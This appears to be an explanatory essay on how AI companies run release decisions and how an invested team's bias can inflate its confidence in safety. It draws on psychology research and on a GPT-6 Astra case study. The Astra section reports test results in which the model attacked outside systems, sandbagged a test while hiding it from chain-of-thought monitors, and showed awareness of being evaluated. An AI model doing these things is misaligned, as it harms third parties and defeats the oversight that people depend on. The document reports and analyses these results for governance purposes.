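# Structuring AI release decision meetings so that a team's investment does not inflate its confidence in safety

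## Who decides that a model is safe to release, and what a good decision would be

In a release decision, an AI company chooses whether to deploy a new model, deploy it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. Before deciding, the companies that build the most capable systems test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks, and build safeguards against them. Company staff run much of that testing, write up the results and argue over what they mean. Many of them belong to an invested team, meaning people whose work, reputation or money depends on the model being released.

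Psychologists have studied how groups reach judgments for more than sixty years, though mostly with students and managers and almost never with AI developers. Their experiments are relevant to whether discussing the evidence makes an invested team more optimistic than the evidence warrants and, if so, which way of running the meeting corrects this. Applying them requires knowing who actually makes the release decision and how to tell a good decision from a lucky one.

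### The companies' own procedures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, governs release decisions for the Claude models. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then review the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and outside experts usually comment as well. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how it affects deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board.

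The board and the Trust must themselves approve the report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' models already pose.

Not every launch comes with a Risk Report. When Anthropic deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must provide a separate analysis of that model, but the drafting and comment steps apply only to Risk Reports. External reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive the report at about the same time as the board and the Trust, normally after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within thirty days, and it hopes to move this review earlier. For now, it must arrange a full external review only if the Trust asks for one or if a heavily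 redacted report covers models that can automate AI research.

The corresponding rules for ChatGPT and the models behind it are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it defines a High threshold and a higher Critical threshold. The Critical threshold marks abilities that could open a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

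Staff first run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed one, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could come about, the measures against each, how well those measures work, the risk that remains and the limits of the evidence. The group then has three options:

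1. It can find that it is confident the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and recommend deployment.
2. It can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards.
3. It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of deployment.

None of these is a flat recommendation to withhold the model, and OpenAI adds that the group will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

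Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chair has the final say within the group, and the rules do not require a vote. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a launch by staying silent. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

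The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (since revised) allows general release of a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels" only after a corporate governance body has judged the model's safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Staff write the case, and at Anthropic and OpenAI the final decision belongs to an executive who answers for the company's commercial success as well as its safety. The process in between is mostly discussion, and the two companies' documents contain almost nothing about how it should run. They do not specify the things that experiments on group judgment vary: who speaks first, whether members write down a view before hearing anyone else's, and whether someone is assigned to argue the other side.

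### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good test of how much the public learns about such a decision. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in a model still under development. It was already dealing with a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI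 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it concluded both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on September 3.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development in this situation until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In August it promised a revision, which Constantin (2026) reported as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Neither the September 1 post nor the launch summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), names a revised version. The post gives only a verbal standard for the safeguards, which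 must "robustly prevent" malicious use and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. Readers can see which protections OpenAI applied, but not how much protection would have been too little. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had made the same complaint about the lower, High standard, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

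The evidence is much fuller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned (severity 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4), compared with 73 of Sol's. Another test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

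Other results in the same document point the other way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 where they ruled it out more explicitly. The model's reasoning had also become harder to monitor. Models of this kind write out a chain of thought before they answer, and safety staff use automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that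 if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI says its alignment tests, which found Astra more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". The decision therefore relies heavily on tests with a known weakness, which is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with three days of access, saw such awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. When OpenAI removed the visibly aware cases from its own simulation results, Astra still received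 about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This check helps, but it only catches awareness that the model puts into words, and Astra puts less into words than Sol did.

The system card has only one sentence about the deliberation, which states that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. That sentence, the September 1 post and the launch summary include no probability of severe harm, no vote count and no mention of disagreement within the company. People may still have disagreed or written down a number. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, states that the company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks and from loss of control. It also states that the company records why it accepts a model's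 remaining risk, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. If such estimates exist for Astra, outsiders cannot check how accurate they are.

OpenAI seems to regard its documentation as unfinished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Anthropic (2026) described a similar difficulty in February when it explained why it thought Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research ability. It wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As test results become less conclusive, release decisions depend more on the judgment of the people in the meeting.

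### A forecast and a limit

The statement "the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk" combines two judgments. The first is a forecast of how likely severe harm is if the company releases this model with these safeguards. The second is a limit on how likely severe harm can be before release is wrong.

A toy calculation separates them. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing the model, *L* the loss if severe harm follows, and *p* the probability of that harm. Release then beats withholding when *pL* is smaller than *B*, or in other words when *p* is below *B/L*. If the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, the limit is one in a thousand. Now suppose two members of a committee both put *p* at one in 2,000, and one of them sets the limit at one in 1,000 while the other sets it at one in 10,000. They will disagree about the release without disagreeing about the model, and no further test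 of the model's abilities will bring them together. (Real committees can also restrict or delay a launch, so there are several values of *p* to compare, and a delay may buy better evidence.)

Anthropic's policy partly separates the two judgments by requiring a Risk Report to assess the risk that remains for each threat, then explain separately whether the benefits justify it. OpenAI's framework separates them less fully than its assigned roles suggest. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and the chief executive accepts it, but the group needs some limit in mind to call a risk "sufficiently" small, and the framework doesn't give a numerical one.

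Competition mostly affects the limit on acceptable risk. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it admits this publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Whether or not these arguments are sound, they concern what would happen without the release and do not change the chance that this particular model helps cause a disaster.

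An invested team can underestimate *p*. It can also forecast *p* soundly but overrate the benefit, and so accept a looser limit. Minutes that record only "approved" do not show which error occurred. The experiments on optimism and accuracy mostly concern forecasts, so they can help with estimating *p* but are much less useful for deciding how much risk a company may impose on everyone else.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

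Confidence is how sure people are of a judgment, and accuracy is how close the judgment comes to what happens. Either can change without the other. A meeting that leaves everybody worried has reduced their confidence that the model is safe, but it has not necessarily made anyone's judgment more accurate.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the events they forecast. If a committee gives each of a hundred launches a 10% chance of a serious incident, and about ten have one, its 10% forecasts are well calibrated. Optimistic bias is a systematic tendency to forecast better outcomes than occur. A committee with this bias gives harms a lower probability, on average, than the rate at which they happen. One low forecast does not establish bias, because the model may be safe.

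A good release decision needs more than calibrated risk estimates. If ten of a hundred models turn out to be unsafe, a committee that gave every model a 10% chance of being unsafe would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would not help it decide which models to hold back.

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecast is *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − *p*)²; otherwise the score is *p*². The expected score is therefore

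*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore does best by stating what they believe.

If the true probability that outsiders publish a way around the model's safeguards within a month of launch is 20%, a perfect forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. An optimistic team that says 5% can expect 0.1825. If the chair then runs an exercise that frightens the team into saying 35%, the expected score is again 0.1825. The team has become far less confident in the safeguards but no more accurate. Because the Brier score penalizes too much worry and too little equally, detecting optimism requires comparing the average forecast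 with how often the events actually happen. If a missed danger does more harm than a needless delay, as it usually does when the potential harm is severe, the limit should account for that, because shading the forecast toward caution only hides the team's belief from the decision-maker.

Better discussion is a third thing again. A meeting may bring up more facts and more objections, and still end in a worse number.

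### Why launches cannot settle the question

The outcome of a single launch cannot show whether a committee judged the risk well. If the committee estimates a 5% chance of harm and harm follows, the estimate may have been badly wrong, or this may have been the one case in twenty. If no harm follows, that result doesn't distinguish a careful committee from a careless one.

Many launches help to show whether forecasts are accurate when the events are common, but they help very little when the event is a catastrophe. Suppose the true risk is one in 1,000 per launch. One committee forecasts exactly that, and another forecasts one in 100,000, a hundred times too low. Nothing happens in 999 launches out of 1,000, and each time the optimistic committee gets the better Brier score because its forecast was nearer to zero. The accurate committee wins over the very long run, but only by about one millionth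 of a point per launch. A logarithmic score would penalize the optimistic committee much more, but only once the catastrophe had occurred. It would take about 3,000 launches to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such catastrophe.

Companies do not have 3,000 launches to draw on. Twenty launches without a catastrophe can rule out only a risk above roughly 14% per launch, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that assumes the twenty models were equally dangerous, although each new model is typically more capable than the last.

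Selection also makes a committee's forecasts hard to check. If the committee holds a model back, nobody learns whether the release would have done harm, so its highest forecasts of risk can't be scored. If it adds safeguards in response to a high forecast, that forecast no longer describes the risk of the model as released. Some harms also can't be clearly traced to the model.

A company can score forecasts of smaller, frequent events if each forecast has a date and a rule for settling it. Some failures show up quickly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users. Before a launch, members could each state the probability that an outside tester breaks a given safeguard within thirty days, or that the rate of serious flags in real use exceeds the rate in simulation. Astra's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks would have been a good starting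 point for such a forecast. A few dozen of these questions per launch would show within about a year whether a team tends to be too optimistic about such events. Applying that result to catastrophes means assuming that the same bias carries over, since the team has never had any feedback on them. Still, if a team is consistently too hopeful about small failures, its board has some reason to discount its assurances about large ones.

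## How building a model affects its builders' judgment of it

If a company found that one of its teams was regularly too hopeful, it would still need to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. People who chose to build a model may stick with that choice after bad news. People who have spent months arguing that it is safe may come to believe the argument. People who will earn money or a promotion from the launch may lean towards the answer that lets it go ahead. Researchers have tested all three explanations, though not on AI developers deciding about a release. The best-known explanation, that people stick with their own past choices, has fared worst in replications.

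### Sticking with a choice that is failing

Escalation of commitment means continuing to back a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. The standard experiment is in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976). Students played a finance executive at a struggling company and chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who saw their chosen division lose money gave it 64.8% of the new funds on average, while those who saw it recover gave it 46.0%. In a comparison group, where someone else had made the first choice, students favoured the losing division less strongly.

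The students had no way to work out which division would earn more in future, so giving more to the one that had done badly was not necessarily a mistake. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) pointed out that a sensible person could have defended either split. Armstrong and his colleagues also failed to reproduce Staw's result. They kept his materials, changed the subject to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. In five of the seven, students gave more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly. In the other two they gave more to the one that had done badly, as in Staw's study, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. An earlier replication by Singer and Singer stayed closer to the original and put 96 people in the condition where Staw's effect had been strongest. They reinvested 46%, compared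 with 64.8% in Staw's study.

More recent replications have not settled the question. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's case into Polish and gave it to a sample one and a half times the size of his. Participants put more money into the more successful division, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. Staw had also asked the students responsible for the first choice to justify it in writing, a step this replication left out. The omission could matter if the effect comes from defending a choice rather than making it, although Armstrong and colleagues kept a written explanation and still found no effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw in a preregistered replication, one whose plan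 of analysis the researchers fixed in advance.

By contrast, *Cleaning up the big muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles that drew on more than 160 studies, found more escalation among people responsible for the original decision. However, a meta-analysis can pool only the results that researchers wrote up, and null results often go unreported. Responsibility probably causes some escalation in some settings, but nobody should plan a release meeting assuming that the effect is as large as Staw's figures suggest.

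Research on how responsibility affects people's opinions is more useful. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found in two experiments that people who had made the first choice liked the chosen option more, and that this preference explained why they persisted, with no additional effect of responsibility. Participants who had not made the choice but happened to favour it reinvested about as much as those who had made it.

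Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, reached a similar conclusion using a case with a right answer. Their 142 participants, business students and mid-level managers, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for trucks. Some made the launch decision themselves and were promised a fast track to senior management if it worked. The rest only gave anonymous estimates while a fictional boss decided. Participants then read that, two years later, market share was disappointing because of a production fault that nobody could fix. The analyst's figures showed that the company would do better to sell the equipment than to continue. Of the 130 people in the final analysis, 68 chose to continue.

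Those who had decided to launch the valve were more likely to persist with it. But once the researchers controlled for each person's current beliefs about the valve, the direct effect of having made the decision was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), though a sample this size doesn't rule it out. The main cause of persistence was early optimism about the valve, which led people to give too little weight to the bad news.

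Being invested in a decision doesn't seem to bias what information people look for. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments on people who had just received bad news about an earlier decision, and found no bias in their search for further information. If investment instead biases how people weigh what they find, asking an invested team to run more tests may not do much to correct its judgment.

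For release decisions, these results suggest paying more attention to who already thinks well of the project than to who started it. An executive who joined last month and is excited about the model could misread a bad test result as badly as the engineer who trained it. Half of the valve managers got the answer wrong even though the figures they were given contained it. A safety committee has a harder task, because the evidence on a new model is usually open to several interpretations.

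### Coming to believe one's own case

Somebody has to write the document arguing that a model is safe enough, and somebody has to present it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested whether experienced debaters come to believe what they argue. It studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign people to sides at random, so any difference in belief between the sides must come from the assignment. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of argument with opponents and when the payment for accurate answers was ten times higher.

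An earlier laboratory study suggests that people can become overconfident before they even begin arguing their case. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, gave people an intelligence test and then asked each of them privately how likely they were to be in the top half of a group of four. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers. Some participants learned beforehand that they could soon earn money by persuading others that they had done well. They were more overconfident than a control group that knew of no such opportunity. An engineer who knows days in advance that she must defend her safeguards is in much the same position.

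Debaters argue an assigned side for about an hour in front of judges who reward persuasion, whereas AI staff spend months arguing mostly for things they already believe, and their colleagues may reward candour. The longer exposure might strengthen self-persuasion and a norm of candour might weaken it, but no experiment has measured either effect in an AI company. In comments published by Carnegie Mellon University, Schwardmann suggested that avoiding self-persuasion may take a more collaborative way of arriving at the truth.

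Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format of a safety case encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already thinks. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will nearly always find supporting evidence. In her view, they should instead analyze the system by trying to show that it is unsafe.

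Her paper drew on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, examined the aircraft's safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the case the year before the crash, leaving about 40% of the hazards "open" and roughly another 30% unclassified, and had not made this plain to its customer. Haddon-Cave traced much of the poor work to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so the writers were documenting a conclusion they already held.

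One accident can't show how often safety cases go wrong, and investigators find faults in the paperwork more readily after a crash than they would after a safe flight. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping the format but calling the documents "risk cases" and making them much shorter. Supporters of safety cases add that a written argument at least lets critics see its assumptions, which a verbal assurance does not.

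Anthropic has moved partway towards Leveson's position. Under its policy, colleagues review each draft, and the company promises "significant effort" on investigating the case for risk. The same policy also recommends that developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, which is the kind of assignment she warned about. How much that assignment could bias their judgment depends largely on whether the same people also investigate the case for risk.

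### Judging with a stake in the answer

Money and career prospects could bias a judgment in two ways. People may judge correctly but slant what they report, or these incentives may distort the judgment itself. Paying people for accuracy should help with the first problem, but it does much less for those who already believe their biased answer.

Babcock and Loewenstein, in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), described experiments on how taking a side in a dispute affects people's judgment of the evidence. Pairs of students read the papers from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge would award and earned a bonus if the prediction was close, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. When students learned their role before reading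 the papers, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average about $18,600 higher than the drivers'. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%.

Both groups had the same facts and the same financial stake when they made their predictions, but one group had read the facts as partisans. Most people who assess a new AI model also learn the facts as partisans, because they joined the project long before the test results came in.

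Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found a similar bias in people who were only affiliated with an interested party (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010). Participants valued a company on behalf of a buyer or a seller. Their estimates favoured their own side, even in private judgments for which they had clear incentives to be objective.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pay many of their AI staff partly in shares, so people who assess a model often stand to gain if it sells well. It is hard to say how far the laboratory results apply to them. Their stakes are far larger than a student's bonus, but they would also lose heavily, in money and reputation, if their model caused a disaster. The risk of such losses works well as an incentive to prevent failures that would quickly lower the share price. It is a weaker incentive to prevent a very large but unlikely catastrophe, because shareholders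 can lose no more than their shares, however many other people are hurt.

Warning people about the bias did not help in the lawsuit experiments, because students who read about it expected to find it in their opponent. Having each side write down the weaknesses of its own case before predicting the award did help. The gap between the two sides' predictions shrank from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and failed negotiations fell from 35% to 4%. Agreement between two partisans is only indirect evidence of accuracy, but a safety team could complete the exercise in an afternoon.

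### Rules and newcomers

Instead of correcting an invested team's judgment, an organization can give the decision to someone else. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested this on senior executives, using an earlier version of the valve case. The executives had launched a product that was now failing, and they had to decide whether to stop. Between 45% and 100% of them carried on, depending on the condition. The researchers also showed the same financial information to 20 academic experts, who all chose to stop.

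The study then compared five aids to the decision. Giving executives better information did little, as did having them commit at launch to a stopping rule they devised themselves. The most effective aid was bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop, followed closely by committing executives at launch to a rule that was already fixed. No aid reduced persistence to the level of the control group, and even in that group 14 of 41 managers carried on.

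The result about self-written rules is awkward for AI companies because they write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy once implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, but version 3.0 dropped this in February 2026. OpenAI promised its own rewrite in August, when Astra was close to the Critical threshold. Neither episode proves escalation, and Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals concerns how much risk is acceptable, not how much risk it forecasts. But a rule that its author can revise is unlikely to constrain that author once following it becomes burdensome, whatever the reason for the revision.

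Stopping rules can also give a company a reason not to find that a model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes this problem as part of Anthropic's case for changing its old policy, under which such a finding triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A fixed rule takes discretion out of the decision, but some of that discretion moves into the measurement that triggers the rule. The valve executives could not influence the measurement because the experimenters supplied the sales figures, whereas in an AI company the people who would have to stop often run the tests themselves.

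Outsiders therefore need to write the rule and do the measuring. Anthropic takes a similar position on the industry as a whole, writing that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate.

The best evidence from real organisations on how newcomers decide comes from banks. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that when senior managers left, their banks set aside more money against problem loans and wrote more of them off. This fits the idea that the departing managers had been defending loans they had approved. But a new manager also has good reason to write off a predecessor's loans at once, since the predecessor takes the blame and later profits look better. The study therefore shows that newcomers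 decide differently, but not whether they judge the loans more accurately.

An executive at an AI company who has never worked on a model might be able to hold it back without losing face. But if the findings of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues apply there, distance from the project is not enough, because a newcomer who already wants the launch would probably behave like the people they replaced. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group draws its members from across the company, so some of them won't have helped build a given model, but that doesn't separate them from the company's hopes for it.

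### What outsiders do not know

The obvious objection to outside review is that the people who trained a model know more about it, including which tests were fragile, which results were surprising and which safeguard was added in the last week. A reviewer working from a report to a deadline may miss all of this. Haddon-Cave took this concern seriously. He wanted risk cases to be "home-grown", among other qualities, meaning that the people who know and run the system should write them instead of consultants.

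A small calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose the true chance that outside testers break a safeguard within a month is 20%. An insider's estimates average 10%, so they are biased, but they vary little, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An outsider's estimates average the correct 20% but have a standard deviation of 12 points. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation:

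- Insider: 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0125
- Outsider: 0.12² = 0.0144

The insider, though biased, is the better forecaster. If the two forecasters' errors are independent, the mean of their estimates is biased 5 points low, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points and an expected squared error of about 0.0067, roughly half the insider's. An outsider who would do worse alone can therefore still improve the estimate considerably. With a larger insider bias or a better-informed outsider, the outsider would be the more accurate of the two.

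This calculation assumes that insiders and outsiders make independent errors. An outsider who learns everything from the insiders' report will repeat its omissions, which reduces the gain. So the best reply to the objection is to give outsiders more direct access to the system, with the builders present to supply facts and answer questions while someone else decides. Anthropic seeks informed criticism differently, by sharing the unredacted final report with at least 200 of its employees. They know the technology well, but most have an interest in the outcome.

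Another response is to keep the original decision-makers and change how they frame the first decision. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the initial project as a real option, a first stage that gives the right to continue later but no duty to do so. People who had assessed the project this way judged later bad news about key events to be more negative and more important. They escalated their commitment less, and the study recommends keeping them in such cases. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 1997 study that favoured a new decision-maker, so the finding qualifies their earlier advice.

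A company could copy the idea by approving a launch in stages. It might first release a model to a few hundred customers and specify in advance which events would stop the next stage, such as a confirmed bypass of a particular safeguard. This suits dangers that show up gradually, but it doesn't help if the model's first serious failure would be a catastrophe, or if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and cannot recall them.

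Companies may not be able to rely on the prospect of outside scrutiny alone to discipline insiders. In *Deescalation strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) reported that people escalated their commitment less when they expected to answer for how they decided and not only for the result. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials as closely as they could and did not find the effect. A public database of replications also lists their second attempt, which used a stronger form of accountability, as a failure.

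### Anthropic's rules for external reviewers

Anthropic's rules for external review of its Risk Reports prohibit financial interests in Anthropic for the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their reporting chain. These individuals also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests, particularly with the ways such tests can mislead. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

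One looser clause says that reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. A consultancy that earns half its income from AI developers would pass, and given what Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found about mere affiliation, that share is enough to bias its judgment. An independent adviser can also fail to check the work. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry found that the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the RAF's safety case, had supported BAE's work without reading the reports. Anthropic requires the review to be published, which makes that failure harder to hide.

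Timing is a bigger weakness. Reviewers may get the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do and have 30 days to comment, so they can finish about five weeks after the board receives it, and even longer after the two executives approved it. Even when the board and the Trust must give their own approval, the policy does not require them to wait for the reviewers. Since not every launch comes with a Risk Report, the models may already be in public use. In the 1997 experiment, the newcomer took over in time to decide whether to stop or continue, whereas Anthropic's reviewers comment on a decision that two insiders have already made. If early beliefs are as hard to change as Biyalogorsky and colleagues found, late criticism will have to be unusually strong to reverse that decision.

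Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations do this kind of work yet, and it calls the arrangement an experiment. Williams and Freund, writing about version 3.0, accept that there may be none yet but think the company could do more to help create them, for instance by committing to work with them. Until such organisations exist, they write, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They also suggest requiring board approval before the company deploys any model above a set level of capability.

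Reviewers begin with the company's finished report, so their first impression of the model is the one its builders chose to give. The students in the lawsuit experiments judged more evenly when they read the case materials before being assigned a side. Anthropic could send reviewers the raw test results first, ask for a written estimate of the risk, and only then let them read the argument that the risk is acceptable.

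## Group polarization: why discussion can strengthen the view a group began with

Reviewers who have each written down an estimate still have to talk to one another before anyone decides. In many experiments, discussion moved groups further in the direction their members already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Suppose four engineers rate a model's safeguards at 1, 1, 2 and 2 on a scale from −3 (useless) to +3 (excellent), for an average of 1.5. The group has polarized if its average rises to 2.2 after discussion, but not if it falls to 0.8.

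Group polarization usually leaves members closer together than they started but further from neutral, although the name suggests a split into camps. Agreement alone does not count as polarization. If the four engineers all settle on 1.5, they agree completely, but their average has not moved. Polarization also differs from groupthink, a term that the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in 1972, which is a breakdown in which a group protects its harmony by silencing dissenters and explaining away warnings. Polarization can happen without such a breakdown, in a frank, friendly meeting where everyone speaks.

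Conformity, or moving to where other people already stand, is harder to separate from polarization. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude illustrated why in *Group-Induced Extremization* (1973), a review of the early experiments, by imagining four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. If only the objector moves, from −2 to 0, the group's average rises from 1.5 to 2.0, even though no supporter has become keener and the members' average distance from neutral has fallen from 2.5 to 2.0. The three suspected that much of what researchers called polarization was a minority giving way like this. They accepted that this couldn't explain all of it, because Myers and Bishop had found in 1971 that individuals also became more extreme on topics where most of the group began on the same side. A chair who sees only the average cannot tell whether the supporters grew more certain or the objector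 gave way.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

The research began with Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Its questionnaire described personal dilemmas. In one, an electrical engineer with a secure job considers joining a new company with an uncertain future, and participants choose the lowest chance of the company's success at which they would advise him to take the new job. Groups accepted lower chances than their members had accepted alone. Psychologists had expected groups to be moderate, so this "risky shift" prompted a decade of experiments.

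Participants answer the questionnaire by giving the lowest chance of the new company's survival that they would accept, without estimating its actual chance. Taken literally, the risky shift is therefore evidence that discussion can loosen a committee's limit on acceptable risk, but not that it lowers anyone's estimate of the risk.

Researchers soon found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious instead. In a 1971 experiment by Fraser, Gouge and Billig, groups gave advice on a scale from 1 (take the risk) to 7 (play safe). On dilemmas where people leaned towards risk, discussion moved the average from 2.42 to 1.67. Where they leaned towards caution, it moved the average from 5.27 to 5.45. The researchers counted only the first shift as polarization.

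Moscovici and Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the effect also occurs without a risky choice, and they gave it its present name. They asked French students how far they agreed with statements about Charles de Gaulle and about Americans, on a scale from −3 to +3. After groups discussed the statements and agreed on answers, the average about de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and the average about Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The shifts persisted when the students then answered alone, but they were fairly small, at about 5% and 8% of the length of the scale.

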